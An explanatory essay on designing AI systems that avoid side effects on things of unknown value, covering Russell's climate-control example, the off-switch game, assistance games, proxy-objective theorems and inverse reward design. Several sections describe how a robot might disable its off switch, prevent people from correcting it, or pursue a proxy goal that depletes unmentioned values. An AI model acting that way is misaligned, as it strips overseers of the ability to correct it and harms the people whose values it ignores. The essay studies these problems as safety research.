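# Designing an AI system that avoids side effects on things whose value it does not know

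## The principle and the climate-control example

Side-effect avoidance is the AI safety problem of building a system that carries out a task without damaging things the task's instructions didn't mention. A side effect is a change that the task did not call for, though researchers nearly always use the term for harmful changes, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room. The robot's designer cannot list everything people would want it to leave alone, so it will eventually encounter things whose value it does not know. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that the system should leave such things as they are, and ask first if it has to change one.

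Russell illustrated the danger in "How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us", an essay published in the *New York Times* in October 2019. He imagined a climate-control system, far more intelligent than people, with the job of returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration, and asked what would happen if it settled on a plan to "reduce the human population to zero". The system in this example works perfectly. Human activity emits carbon dioxide and the objective counts only carbon dioxide, so a world without people scores very well. Russell concluded that people who put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than themselves will lose. Mitchell (2021) quotes the passage and this conclusion in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* in order to disagree with Russell.

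The obvious fix, a rule against killing, might not be enough. In a BBC Radio 4 interview, which Wells reported in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, Russell said that a system under that rule might instead convince people to have fewer children. The population would still fall to zero, but some generations later.

Adding a rule against persuading people about family size, and then more rules after it, would not eventually make the system safe. An optimising system ranks plans by its objective and takes the best one available. A prohibition removes some plans without changing the ranking of the rest. Plans similar to the forbidden one still rank highly for the same reason it did (fewer people, lower emissions), so the system's next choice is likely to come as close to the old result as the wording of the rule allows. A more capable system can find more such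 plans.

The person writing the rules also has to think of every harm beforehand. In a 2022 HIIT interview, *To benefit humans, the best AI is a ‘naive’ AI*, Russell gives the example of someone asking for a cup of coffee. They don't add that it shouldn't cost a thousand euros or that nobody should steal it, because other people already understand that. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes the same point about household objects, arguing that a complex environment contains so many kinds of "vases" that programmers are unlikely to be able to include a penalty for each.

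Broader rules have a different problem. Wells cites Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The law covers everything only if people and robots agree on what counts as harm and which harms outweigh others. Climate change also harms people, so a climate-control system following the law would have to weigh one harm against another, which requires the knowledge of human values that the law was supposed to replace.

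Prohibitions can still be useful. In a board game, or for a machine that can do very little, a designer may well be able to write down everything that matters. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, allows that a fixed objective is appropriate where it is reasonable to suppose the designer has done so.

Some researchers reject the climate story itself. Mitchell objects that it assumes a machine could be superintelligent yet lack basic common sense. Everything known about human minds, Mitchell argues, suggests that intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and common sense. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has similarly argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied to Brooks that the machine may well be aware of the trouble.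 But the trouble affects things that people left out of its goal, so nothing in the goal counts against causing it.

That reply seems right about knowledge. A language model can already explain why people mind broken vases, but the explanation doesn't change how a robot behaves if its objective gives vases no weight. The reply doesn't refute Mitchell's larger claim that knowledge and motives may not be so cleanly separable, though her evidence comes from human beings and it's unclear how much it applies to a machine built in some other way. The problem doesn't depend on superintelligence, since even a fairly stupid robot can break a vase.

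### Leaving things alone, and asking

Russell's alternative is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He set out three principles in *Human Compatible* (2019) and repeats them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Under these principles, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at the start what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He interprets behaviour broadly, counting commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as evidence, along with artifacts and social structures.

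Russell presents the rule about things of unknown value as a consequence of this design, not as a fourth principle. The half about leaving things alone appears in both articles in nearly the same words. To avoid changing attributes of the world whose value is unknown, Russell writes, the robot "will generally engage in 'minimally invasive' behavior", meaning that it achieves the task while leaving those attributes as they were. He lists this claim among the results available within assistance games, two-player models in which a machine must serve a human's reward function without knowing it at the start. "Generally" is a vague word for a result, and it is not obvious that uncertainty alone would make the robot so careful. Minimally invasive behavior can still involve helping the human. On Russell's account, even a robot with no knowledge of human preferences would take "empowering" actions,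 which widen the set of things the human can do.

He explains the half about asking most plainly in interviews. He told HIIT that a system that knows how little it knows about human preferences will be cautious, and "If it has to make changes, it would ask permission." In another interview, which the website Make Tech Easier relayed, he said the machines "ask before doing anything that messes with part of the world". The second rule is broader. Under the first, a robot would ask now and then, when it has to change something of unknown value. The second covers anything that disturbs the world, so the robot would ask about every door it opens, and its owner would soon switch it off.

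The milder version fits better with the half about leaving things alone. A system that only left things alone would get stuck as soon as a task required it to touch something of unknown value, so it also needs to be able to ask. If it only asked, though, it would trouble people with many questions it could have avoided by taking another route. According to the BBC Radio 4 programme note for *AI: A Future for Humans*, one of Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures, machines of his design would combine the two, being "deferential to humans, cautious and minimally invasive in their behaviour".

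### A robot, a door and a vase

In a small example, a household robot has to carry a box from the hall to the study. The short route goes through a door, and pushing the door hard will knock over a vase just behind it. The long route goes through the kitchen.

The standard model for a problem of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (where the robot and the box are, whether the vase is whole), actions (push the door, turn left), the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, and not on how the robot got there. A feature is one measurable aspect of a state, such as the number of intact vases. The reward function is the rule that scores states or actions, and the robot tries to make the total score as high as it can. *Asking Smarter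 Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn what people prefer, uses a common form of reward function, a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s, and w₁ is the weight on that feature. The score of a course of action is the sum of the scores of the states along the way. The robot does not know the person's true weights.

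This example uses invented numbers to show how a vase gets broken. Let φ₁ be 1 when the box is in the study and 0 otherwise, and let φ₂ be the number of intact vases. The robot passes through eleven states in total. If it goes through the door, the box is in the study for seven states and the vase is intact for only the first two. If it goes through the kitchen, the box is in the study for five states and the vase is intact for all eleven.

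A designer who thought only about the box would set w₁ to 0.8 and w₂ to 0. The door then scores 5.6 and the kitchen 4.0, so the robot breaks the vase. If the designer remembers vases and sets w₂ to 0.1, the door still scores higher, 5.8 to 5.1. The kitchen scores higher only when w₂ is above about 0.18. So the robot needs to know roughly how much people like vases compared with getting the box a little sooner, not just that they like them.

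A robot of Russell's kind would start with a prior rather than a single value for w₂. A prior is the set of probabilities the robot gives to different accounts of human values before it sees any evidence. It might think the vase equally likely to be worth nothing or to have a weight of 0.4, then revise those probabilities as it watched and listened to the household. For this robot, the number of intact vases is a feature of unknown value, meaning the robot can represent it without knowing whether, or how much, anyone cares about it.

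The broken vase is a side effect of fetching the box. So is a door the robot leaves open, which may do no harm or may let the cat out.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The robot in the hall might not know what its push will do, such as whether the door will stop short of the vase. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* discusses in detail a robot's uncertainty about what is true at the start, what effects its actions have, and what else has happened in the meantime that it did not cause. Better sensors and more experience reduce this kind of uncertainty. Russell dates the field's acceptance of it to the 1980s.

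Or the robot might correctly predict that the vase will break but not know whether anybody minds. The vase could be an heirloom, or its owner could be about to throw it away. Knowing more physics won't help, because the evidence has to come from people. Russell calls uncertainty about objectives "surprisingly understudied" and complains that AI researchers kept assuming perfect knowledge of the objective long after they had stopped assuming it about everything else. His example is a program that recommends medical treatments, where the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers differ from case to case and the program cannot know them in advance.

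Russell's principle addresses this ignorance of value. The carbon dioxide machine, however, is not designed to be uncertain, since its reward function fixes the weight on human life at zero. Russell wants to replace that false certainty with ignorance that the machine takes into account.

The remaining possibility is that the robot's model is missing something people care about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Presumably its model included floors and dirt but had no category for a mess that gets worse with cleaning. The robot's objective, a clean floor, was also what its owner wanted. The paper points out that this sort of harm can occur even when the two match.

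Russell's principle has particular trouble with a feature the robot doesn't represent. The robot has no weight for that feature to be uncertain about, so it can't know to leave the feature alone or ask someone about it. Methods for learning preferences often set this problem aside. *Asking Smarter Questions*, for instance, assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, which may come from a designer, from learning, or from a large language model given a description of the task. A language model will probably list more features than a designer would, but it is still hard to tell what a list is missing.

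### The frame problem

The difficulty of handling things that nobody mentions is older than machine learning. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were developing the situation calculus, a logical language in which a robot could reason about how its actions change the world, and they noticed that rules about change are not enough. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives the example of a robot with one rule for when it can drop an object and another for what dropping it does. A program cannot deduce from these rules alone that all the objects in the room keep their colour. Someone has to state that separately, as a frame axiom. Another frame axiom has to state that an unbroken object stays unbroken after the drop if it is not the one the robot dropped or is not fragile. The frame problem is that a realistic world needs a great many of these axioms,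 all of which a person has to think of and a program has to reason through.

*A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* credits the logicians Kowalski, Schubert and Reiter with a way around this problem. Roughly, if someone has written down all the ways in which actions change things, a systematic procedure can add that everything else stays the same.

Shah, Krasheninnikov, Alexander and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, which Russell cites for minimally invasive behaviour, extend the frame problem from facts to rewards. They observe that a reward function is likely to specify what to do and omit what not to do. In the logicians' solution to the frame problem, a property that nobody mentions stays as it was. This default does not carry over automatically to a reward function written as a weighted sum, because a feature that nobody mentions gets a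 weight of zero, which permits any change to it. Russell's principle would in effect restore the default by having the system leave unmentioned features as they are.

Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, include side effects in a short list of research problems. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but will do so only if already worried about it. They suggest that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of miniature test environments for safety problems, uses the same example and calls for a general heuristic against side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse.

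Amodei and colleagues had two reasons to hope for a general solution. Side effects are similar across very different tasks, since knocking over furniture is probably bad whatever the task. They are also likely to be harmful on average, because they disturb a state of affairs that may reflect what people want. This second reason is the closest the paper comes to arguing that an AI should leave unknown things alone. It is strongest indoors, where somebody chose where to put the vase, and much weaker for the atmosphere, whose present composition is partly a by-product of people doing other things.

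## Working out whether uncertainty alone makes a system careful

A robot that delivers one box can break only a limited number of vases on the way. An incomplete goal does more damage when the system can keep raising its score and each increase must take something from the rest of the world. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this is bound to end badly.

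Their model has L features that a person values (attributes, in the paper's terms). The person's utility function U scores whole states of the world and rises with every feature. The features share a limited resource, so past some point one can increase only if another decreases. Mathematically, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every feature. Each feature also has a minimum value. The designer gives the robot a stand-in goal, or proxy, that depends on only J of the L features, and the robot maximizes it.

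Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but puts only revenue and engagement in the proxy because well-being is hard to measure. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. As an invented starting point, suppose the system has 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18. Shifting some attention towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total peaks at 20, with 5 of each. But the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being, so the system keeps going until it has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In the paper's own simulation, utility eventually fell below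 its starting level whichever two features the proxy contained.

The general theorem needs two further conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. Formally, for every level of utility u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Diminishing returns can produce this condition. Second, at least one feature missing from the proxy must have a low floor, so that things can get very bad before the feature reaches it. Then, for any u, however low, the robot eventually drives the person's utility down to u or below, provided the floor is low enough for that u. This holds whichever features the proxy includes and however the robot raises the proxy.

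The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the possible states that give the person at least u. From there, the robot can lower an unmentioned feature slightly and use the freed resource to increase a feature in the proxy, which raises the score. So the states with the highest proxy scores all give the person less than u, and the robot is heading for those states.

The theorem is about a robot that never stops optimising, but a robot told to "put the box in the study" can finish its task, and a household with three vases can lose at most three. The theorem applies much better to goals such as revenue, where more always counts as better.

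*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a shared resource. It calculates how much information about people's preferences a designer would have to put into a fixed goal to make it safe for a very capable system. The amount is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the system needs to be given, since most will turn out to be unreachable. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests this could mean millions or billions of terabytes. An agent acting at random would do little harm in the same setting, because it isn't competent enough to bring about the bad outcomes.

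That estimate assumes that the system can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues argue that the total could be about as large even for a system that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. But human preferences also have patterns across these groups, so the real total may be much smaller.

A designer who lists everything that matters can still get the weights wrong, as with the vase. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a designer gives a small reward to something that is useful only as a means to a goal, and the system keeps pursuing the means and never moves on to the goal.

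Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine a robot that holds every unmentioned feature at its starting value. If the proxy matches the person's preferences over the remaining features, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the person. This is a good argument for leaving things alone. But they put the restriction into the model by hand, and they expect it to be hard to build because the robot would have to protect many features that nobody has listed. Russell hopes that uncertainty about human preferences would lead the robot to restrict itself.

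### Averaging the uncertainty away

The robot in the hall avoids breaking the vase because of the average weight it gives the vase, so the example supports Russell less than it first seems to. The robot thinks the vase equally likely to have a weight of 0 or 0.4, and its expected score for each route depends only on the average, 0.2. At that weight the kitchen scores 6.2 and the door 6.0, so the robot takes the kitchen, which is the better route whenever the average is above 0.18. A robot certain that the weight was 0.2 would do the same.

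Now suppose the robot also considers that the household might hate the vase and gives equal chances to weights of −0.4 and 0.4. The robot is more uncertain than before, but the average weight is now 0, so the door scores 5.6 to the kitchen's 4.0 and the robot breaks the vase.

Any system that maximises expected reward and cannot learn more about the reward function behaves exactly as it would with the average reward function in place of the uncertain one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as well known. Russell, a co-author of that paper, makes the same point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He writes that uncertainty that nothing can resolve "can be integrated out of any decision problem", which leaves an ordinary problem with a definite, average objective. He adds that this step is invalid if more evidence about the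 true objective might arrive.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for a robot that has finished learning from a person and now acts alone. In their example, the robot has to make office supplies without knowing how much the person values paperclips compared with staples. It watches the person make two staples and concludes that the weight on paperclips, which could have been anything from 0 to 1, is below 1/3. From then on it acts as though the weight were exactly 1/6.

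Averaging can also leave a robot with an incomplete goal. If the robot treats every unlisted feature as equally likely to be good or bad, each has an average weight of zero, so the average reward function contains only the listed features. This is the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Under the theorem's conditions, the robot would deplete the unlisted features as thoroughly as if its designer had forgotten them.

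### A gain of 10 and a stake of 100

An example shows what does make a difference. A robot can do a task worth 10, but doing it will also change a feature whose value the robot doesn't know. The change will turn out to be worth either +100 or −100, so acting is worth 110 in total if the change is good and −90 if it is bad. The robot can act, do nothing, or give up 1 to ask a person who knows whether the change is good and will answer correctly.

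At even odds the two possible changes cancel, so acting is worth 10 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first, half the time the change turns out to be good and the robot goes ahead for 110, and half the time it turns out to be bad and the robot stops at 0. That averages 55, or 54 after subtracting 1 for asking.

If the change is bad with probability 0.9, acting is worth 0.1 × 110 − 0.9 × 90 = −70. Asking is worth 0.1 × 110 − 1 = 10.

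| Chance that the change is bad | Act | Do nothing | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 54 |
| 0.9 | −70 | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, a robot that cannot ask will act, however high the stakes. If the change were worth plus or minus a million at even odds, the expected value of acting would still be 10, and the robot would take the same gamble if the task gained only 0.01. This follows from maximising expected value with a symmetrical prior, though most people would call it reckless.

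So a careful robot needs something besides uncertainty. One possibility is a prior that favours the present state, as in the second row, which might be reasonable if people had arranged things that way. In this example, the robot prefers doing nothing once the chance of harm passes 0.55. Another possibility is an aversion to bad outcomes. A robot that compared actions by their worst results would score acting at −90 and doing nothing at 0, so it would leave the feature alone even if the chance of harm were only 0.5. The robot could also have someone to ask, which would still let it go ahead when the change would be welcome.

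### Assistance games

Russell's proposal relies mainly on the machine having someone to ask, or at least to learn from. He says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running. Assistance games describe this mathematically. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in their current form, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

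An assistance game has a human player and a robot player. Like an MDP, it has states and probabilities of moving between them, but the probabilities depend on both players' actions. The reward function contains a parameter θ, which stands for everything about the human's preferences that the robot doesn't know. In the hall, θ would be the weight on the vase. At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not, though both know the prior it is drawn from. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward.

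In an assistance game, the robot and the human share the human's reward. The robot might learn from watching someone in the morning that the person wants coffee, and it does well only if the person gets some. A robot that copied the person's reward function as its own might instead learn to want coffee itself.

Because the players share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot, even though neither has a separate instruction to communicate. In the office-supplies example, the person can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person slightly prefers staples, giving them a weight of 0.51 against 0.49 for paperclips. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person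 therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to show the robot that staples and paperclips are worth almost the same.

An assistance game can still be very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot can choose the best action from the current state and its current beliefs about θ, without remembering the whole history of play. Even so, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used small grid worlds with unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons, and around ten or fewer possible values of the reward parameters. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10^400 possible values. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers computationally efficient algorithms for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly.

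The definition of an assistance game includes no rule against disturbing vases. The solution is still the pair of strategies with the highest expected reward, so if the human never reveals anything about θ, the robot goes back to maximizing its average reward over the possible values of θ. Any extra caution has to come from the chance of learning more about θ.

### The off-switch inequality

The off-switch game is a small assistance game that shows how much this chance is worth. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

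Acting at once is worth E[U], the expected value of U, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot decides alone, it can get the larger of these, max(E[U], 0). If it waits, and the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, the result is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U, so its expectation is at least E[U]. It is also never below 0, so its expectation is at least 0. Putting the two together gives

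E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So waiting is never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value to someone who can choose whether to act on it.

They also give a formula for the advantage of waiting, which is the smaller of two amounts: the expected gain from the cases where U is positive, and the expected loss from the cases where it is negative. In the example with a stake of 100, U is 110 or −90. At even odds the two amounts are 55 and 45, so the answer is worth 45 to the robot. When the change is bad with probability 0.9, the amounts are 11 and 81, and the answer is worth 11. After subtracting the 1 that the robot loses by asking, its net advantage is 44 in the first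 case and 10 in the second, which matches the table. The value of asking grows with the stakes, unlike the value of acting. If the change were worth plus or minus a million at even odds, the answer would be worth almost half a million to the robot.

The derivation assumes that the human knows U and chooses correctly. Mistakes reduce the value of waiting and can make it negative. The derivation also assumes that the human's choice depends on U. If a fair coin decided whether the robot could go ahead, waiting would be worth 5, half of what the robot gets by acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who sends the robot a signal about their preferences, and again finds that the robot never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational.

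The formula also quantifies the problem of unrepresented features. If the robot's model lacks the feature that will change by 100, the robot is certain that U is 10. The answer therefore has no value to it, and it won't ask even if asking would lower utility by only 1.

A designer might try to fix this by making the robot very unsure about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a modified game in which the robot gets a noisy indication of what the human wants and the designer can make it trust that indication less than it should. Lowering this trust made the robot more willing to wait, but beyond a certain point it also made the robot less useful. The robot did best when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified. Usefulness fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a bad sign for systems that can do many things.

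### Information that comes later

The robot doesn't always need an immediate answer. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the human reveals the whole reward function at some later time and the robot can learn nothing before then. Suppose there is a fixed probability p at each step that the human does so. Turner and colleagues prove that, until it happens, the robot should act as though its reward in each state s were

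R′(s) = (1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average best achievable total from s).

The last term is the total reward the robot could collect from s onwards if it knew the true reward function, averaged over all the reward functions it considers possible. The robot also gives less weight to later steps, because the human may have spoken by then. If p is zero, only the average reward is left, and the robot again gambles at even odds.

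If p is above zero, the robot has a reason to spare the vase even if it assigns equal probability to the household loving and hating the vase. An intact vase can be broken later if that is what people want, but a broken one cannot be restored. This comes closer than anything else in the theory to deriving Russell's "minimally invasive" behaviour from uncertainty, since the prior doesn't have to favour the vase. But it only protects against changes that are hard to undo. It would give the robot no reason to avoid rearranging all the furniture if it could easily put everything back.

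A robot that values its own options may also seek more of them than people would like. Turner and colleagues warn that if such a robot shares an environment with people, it might prevent them from correcting it.

At some point the robot may have nothing left to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Rohin Shah, who summarised the argument in a newsletter on Russell's *Human Compatible*, writes that the robot will then maximise the average value across the objectives that remain possible. It then behaves like a machine with a fixed objective, and may have the same reason to disable its off switch.

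Shah doesn't find this very worrying so long as the robot's beliefs are right. Once it has learned all there is to learn, it should know that people don't like being killed, and maximising the average should turn out well. The danger is a robot whose prior excluded the truth from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. That AI is uncertain about what people want and might even ask them, but no answer about colours would make it give up paperclips.

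According to Shah, Russell answers that the machine should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis about human preferences. It could start with fairly simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain people's behaviour badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but doubts that anyone could compute it.

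## Inferring what people value from instructions and surroundings

A robot with a poor prior and nobody to ask may well break the vase, so a designer has good reason to improve the prior before the robot acts. The designer can do this without asking the household, using evidence from the goal somebody wrote for the robot and from the condition of the place where it starts work.

### What a written goal is evidence of

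The designer who thought only about the box gave vases a weight of zero, and a robot that takes the zero literally will treat vases as worthless. But a designer might write a zero after deciding that vases didn't matter, or because vases never came to mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot can judge which is more likely from the settings the designer was thinking of. This method, called inverse reward design, works back from the written reward function to the intended one.

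In the paper "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer called Alice builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass, but has no penalty for lava. On a map without lava, a reward function that also penalised lava would produce the same driving, so she could not have learned from testing which to choose. The robot should therefore treat both as equally likely to be what she meant. People interpret each other similarly when they weigh what a speaker said against what the speaker could have said instead.

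The inference uses Bayes' rule. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w the weights she really wants, and M̃ the training environment, meaning the settings she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good results in M̃, judged by what she really wants:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ contains the average total of each feature when a robot follows w̃ in M̃, so w·φ̃ is the true value of the result to Alice. The number β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. If β is zero she picks one at random, and if it is very high she almost always picks the best. The robot combines this with its prior P(w) to get its revised probabilities, or posterior:

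P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written.

In the box and vase example, suppose the designer can write a vase weight of either 0 or 0.4, the true weight is also one of these, and the robot initially considers both true weights equally likely. As before, β is 1 and the weight on the box is 0.8. If the designer tested the robot in a house with no vases, it would go through the door for a total of 5.6 with either written weight, whatever the true weight. A written weight of 0 is then no evidence about the true weight, so the robot still considers both values equally likely.

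Suppose the test house had a vase behind the door, like the real one. A written zero would then be much stronger evidence that the vase is worthless. A designer who valued the vase at 0.4 would get 6.4 by writing zero and 8.4 by writing 0.4, so she would write zero only about 12% of the time. A designer who didn't value it would write zero about 83% of the time. When the robot reads a zero, it raises its probability that the vase is worthless from 50% to about 87%. The average weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.05, and the robot goes through the door.

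Computing Z̃ takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first sums over a random sample of reward functions. The second treats the behaviour that Alice's reward function produces in training as if she had demonstrated it β times, then applies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour.

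### Lavaland

The experiment took place in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experimenters measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

One of the four versions added lava and gave the robot an indicator for every kind of terrain it would meet, including lava. Another gave the robot two sensors that agreed about every cell in training but disagreed about lava, which looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.

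The remaining two versions were harder because the robot had no indicator for lava. It received 50 numbers about each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, the simulated Alice fitted her reward function directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. In the other, she trained a classifier to sort cells into those three kinds and assigned reward weights to its output.

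Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward function literally, even when Alice fitted her reward function to the raw numbers and the robot had no concept of lava. Many sets of weights fit dirt, grass and target about equally well but give different values to a cell whose numbers resemble none of them, so the robot could detect that the cell's value was uncertain. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because a classifier with only three labels has to label lava as dirt, grass or target, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

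So the method can protect some unrepresented features, provided the robot's sensors register something unusual. It won't help if the candidate reward functions are too crude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees each terrain only as a colour value, so probably no weighted sum of the colours would come close to what Alice wants.

### The cautious planning rule

The robot designed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoids the lava by drawing a sample of reward functions from its posterior and choosing the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Knowing that lava might be bad would not have been enough, because a robot that maximised average reward would ignore its uncertainty, as with the vase.

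The robot can look for the least favourable reward function once for the whole route or separately at each step. Choosing separately is more pessimistic, and it worked considerably better. The experimenters think this is because the robot has only a limited sample of reward functions to choose from. For a whole route, a single sampled function has to give low reward to every kind of terrain at once, whereas at each step it only has to give low reward to the terrain under the robot.

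This rule also needs a zero point. The household in the earlier example might love or hate the vase, with a weight of 0.4 or −0.4. If the robot counts intact vases, the worst total for the kitchen route is −0.4, because the household might hate the vase left standing. The worst total for the door is 4.8, so the cautious robot takes the door and breaks the vase. If the robot instead counts changes from the starting state, an intact vase scores 0 and a broken one −1. The kitchen route is then worth 4.0 whatever the household thinks of the vase, while the door is worth 2.0 at worst, so the robot takes the kitchen route.

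Worst-case planning therefore leaves the vase alone only if the designer has set the reward for leaving it alone to zero. That choice provides much of what Russell wants uncertainty to provide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot whose zero point is the starting state tends to stay where it is when it has little information about the reward. In their tests, though, the best zero point was the average of the features seen in training, which makes the robot try to do what it would have done in training. They suspect this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, and they expect the right choice of zero point to vary.

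The rule's drawback is that the robot also avoids new things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) likewise trains systems to do well in the worst case over a range of plausible reward functions.

The Lavaland results show that the inference can work, but they provide little evidence about real designers. The experimenters drew the written reward function at random in the two easier versions and chose it themselves in the two harder ones, so they never tested the method with a designer who had really forgotten about lava. The model of Alice's mistakes also assumes that they are independent, but a real engineer may make the same mistake every time.

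Users, rather than engineers, also now often write the goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt to an AI agent as a stand-in for what the user wants, which leaves out unstated requirements and alternatives the user has already rejected. Inverse reward design seems a natural way to interpret such a prompt, but it requires knowing which situations the user had in mind. The system can get this information from Alice's training maps, but a chat user usually leaves no record of it.

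A designer can also correct the written goal afterwards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects people's preferences between pairs of behaviours and adjusts the reward only where it was wrongly high. Collecting these preferences takes more of people's time, and the room the robot is in may already contain some of the same information.

### What an intact vase is evidence of

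AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most people would immediately be careful, though they have probably never been in that situation, because they can see that somebody put a lot of effort into building it, and nobody would do that without caring about the result.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* presents a method for inferring what people value from the state of their surroundings. By the time a robot arrives in a house, the people living there have already arranged it to suit themselves. If Alice has walked around a room for years without breaking the fragile vase in it, she has probably been avoiding it. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* uses the same idea to explain why doing nothing is often a good default.

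A written goal and the state of a room can both be treated as choices a person made. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models both with one formula, in which the likelihood of a person choosing an option increases exponentially with the reward it brings. The options are the reward functions the designer could have written, or the states in which the person could have left the room. Shoes lined up by the front door are evidence of what the person values because the person could have left them elsewhere.

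The robot sees only the last state, s₀, and not the actions that produced it. It therefore has to add up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have ended there. If θ stands for the weights in Alice's reward function, then

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(first state) × Π p(action | state, θ) × p(next state | state, action)

The sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀, and the product runs over the steps in each sequence. Alice's values affect the sum only through the probabilities of her actions. The method assumes that she acts almost at random when little is at stake and nearly always takes the best action when a lot is at stake.

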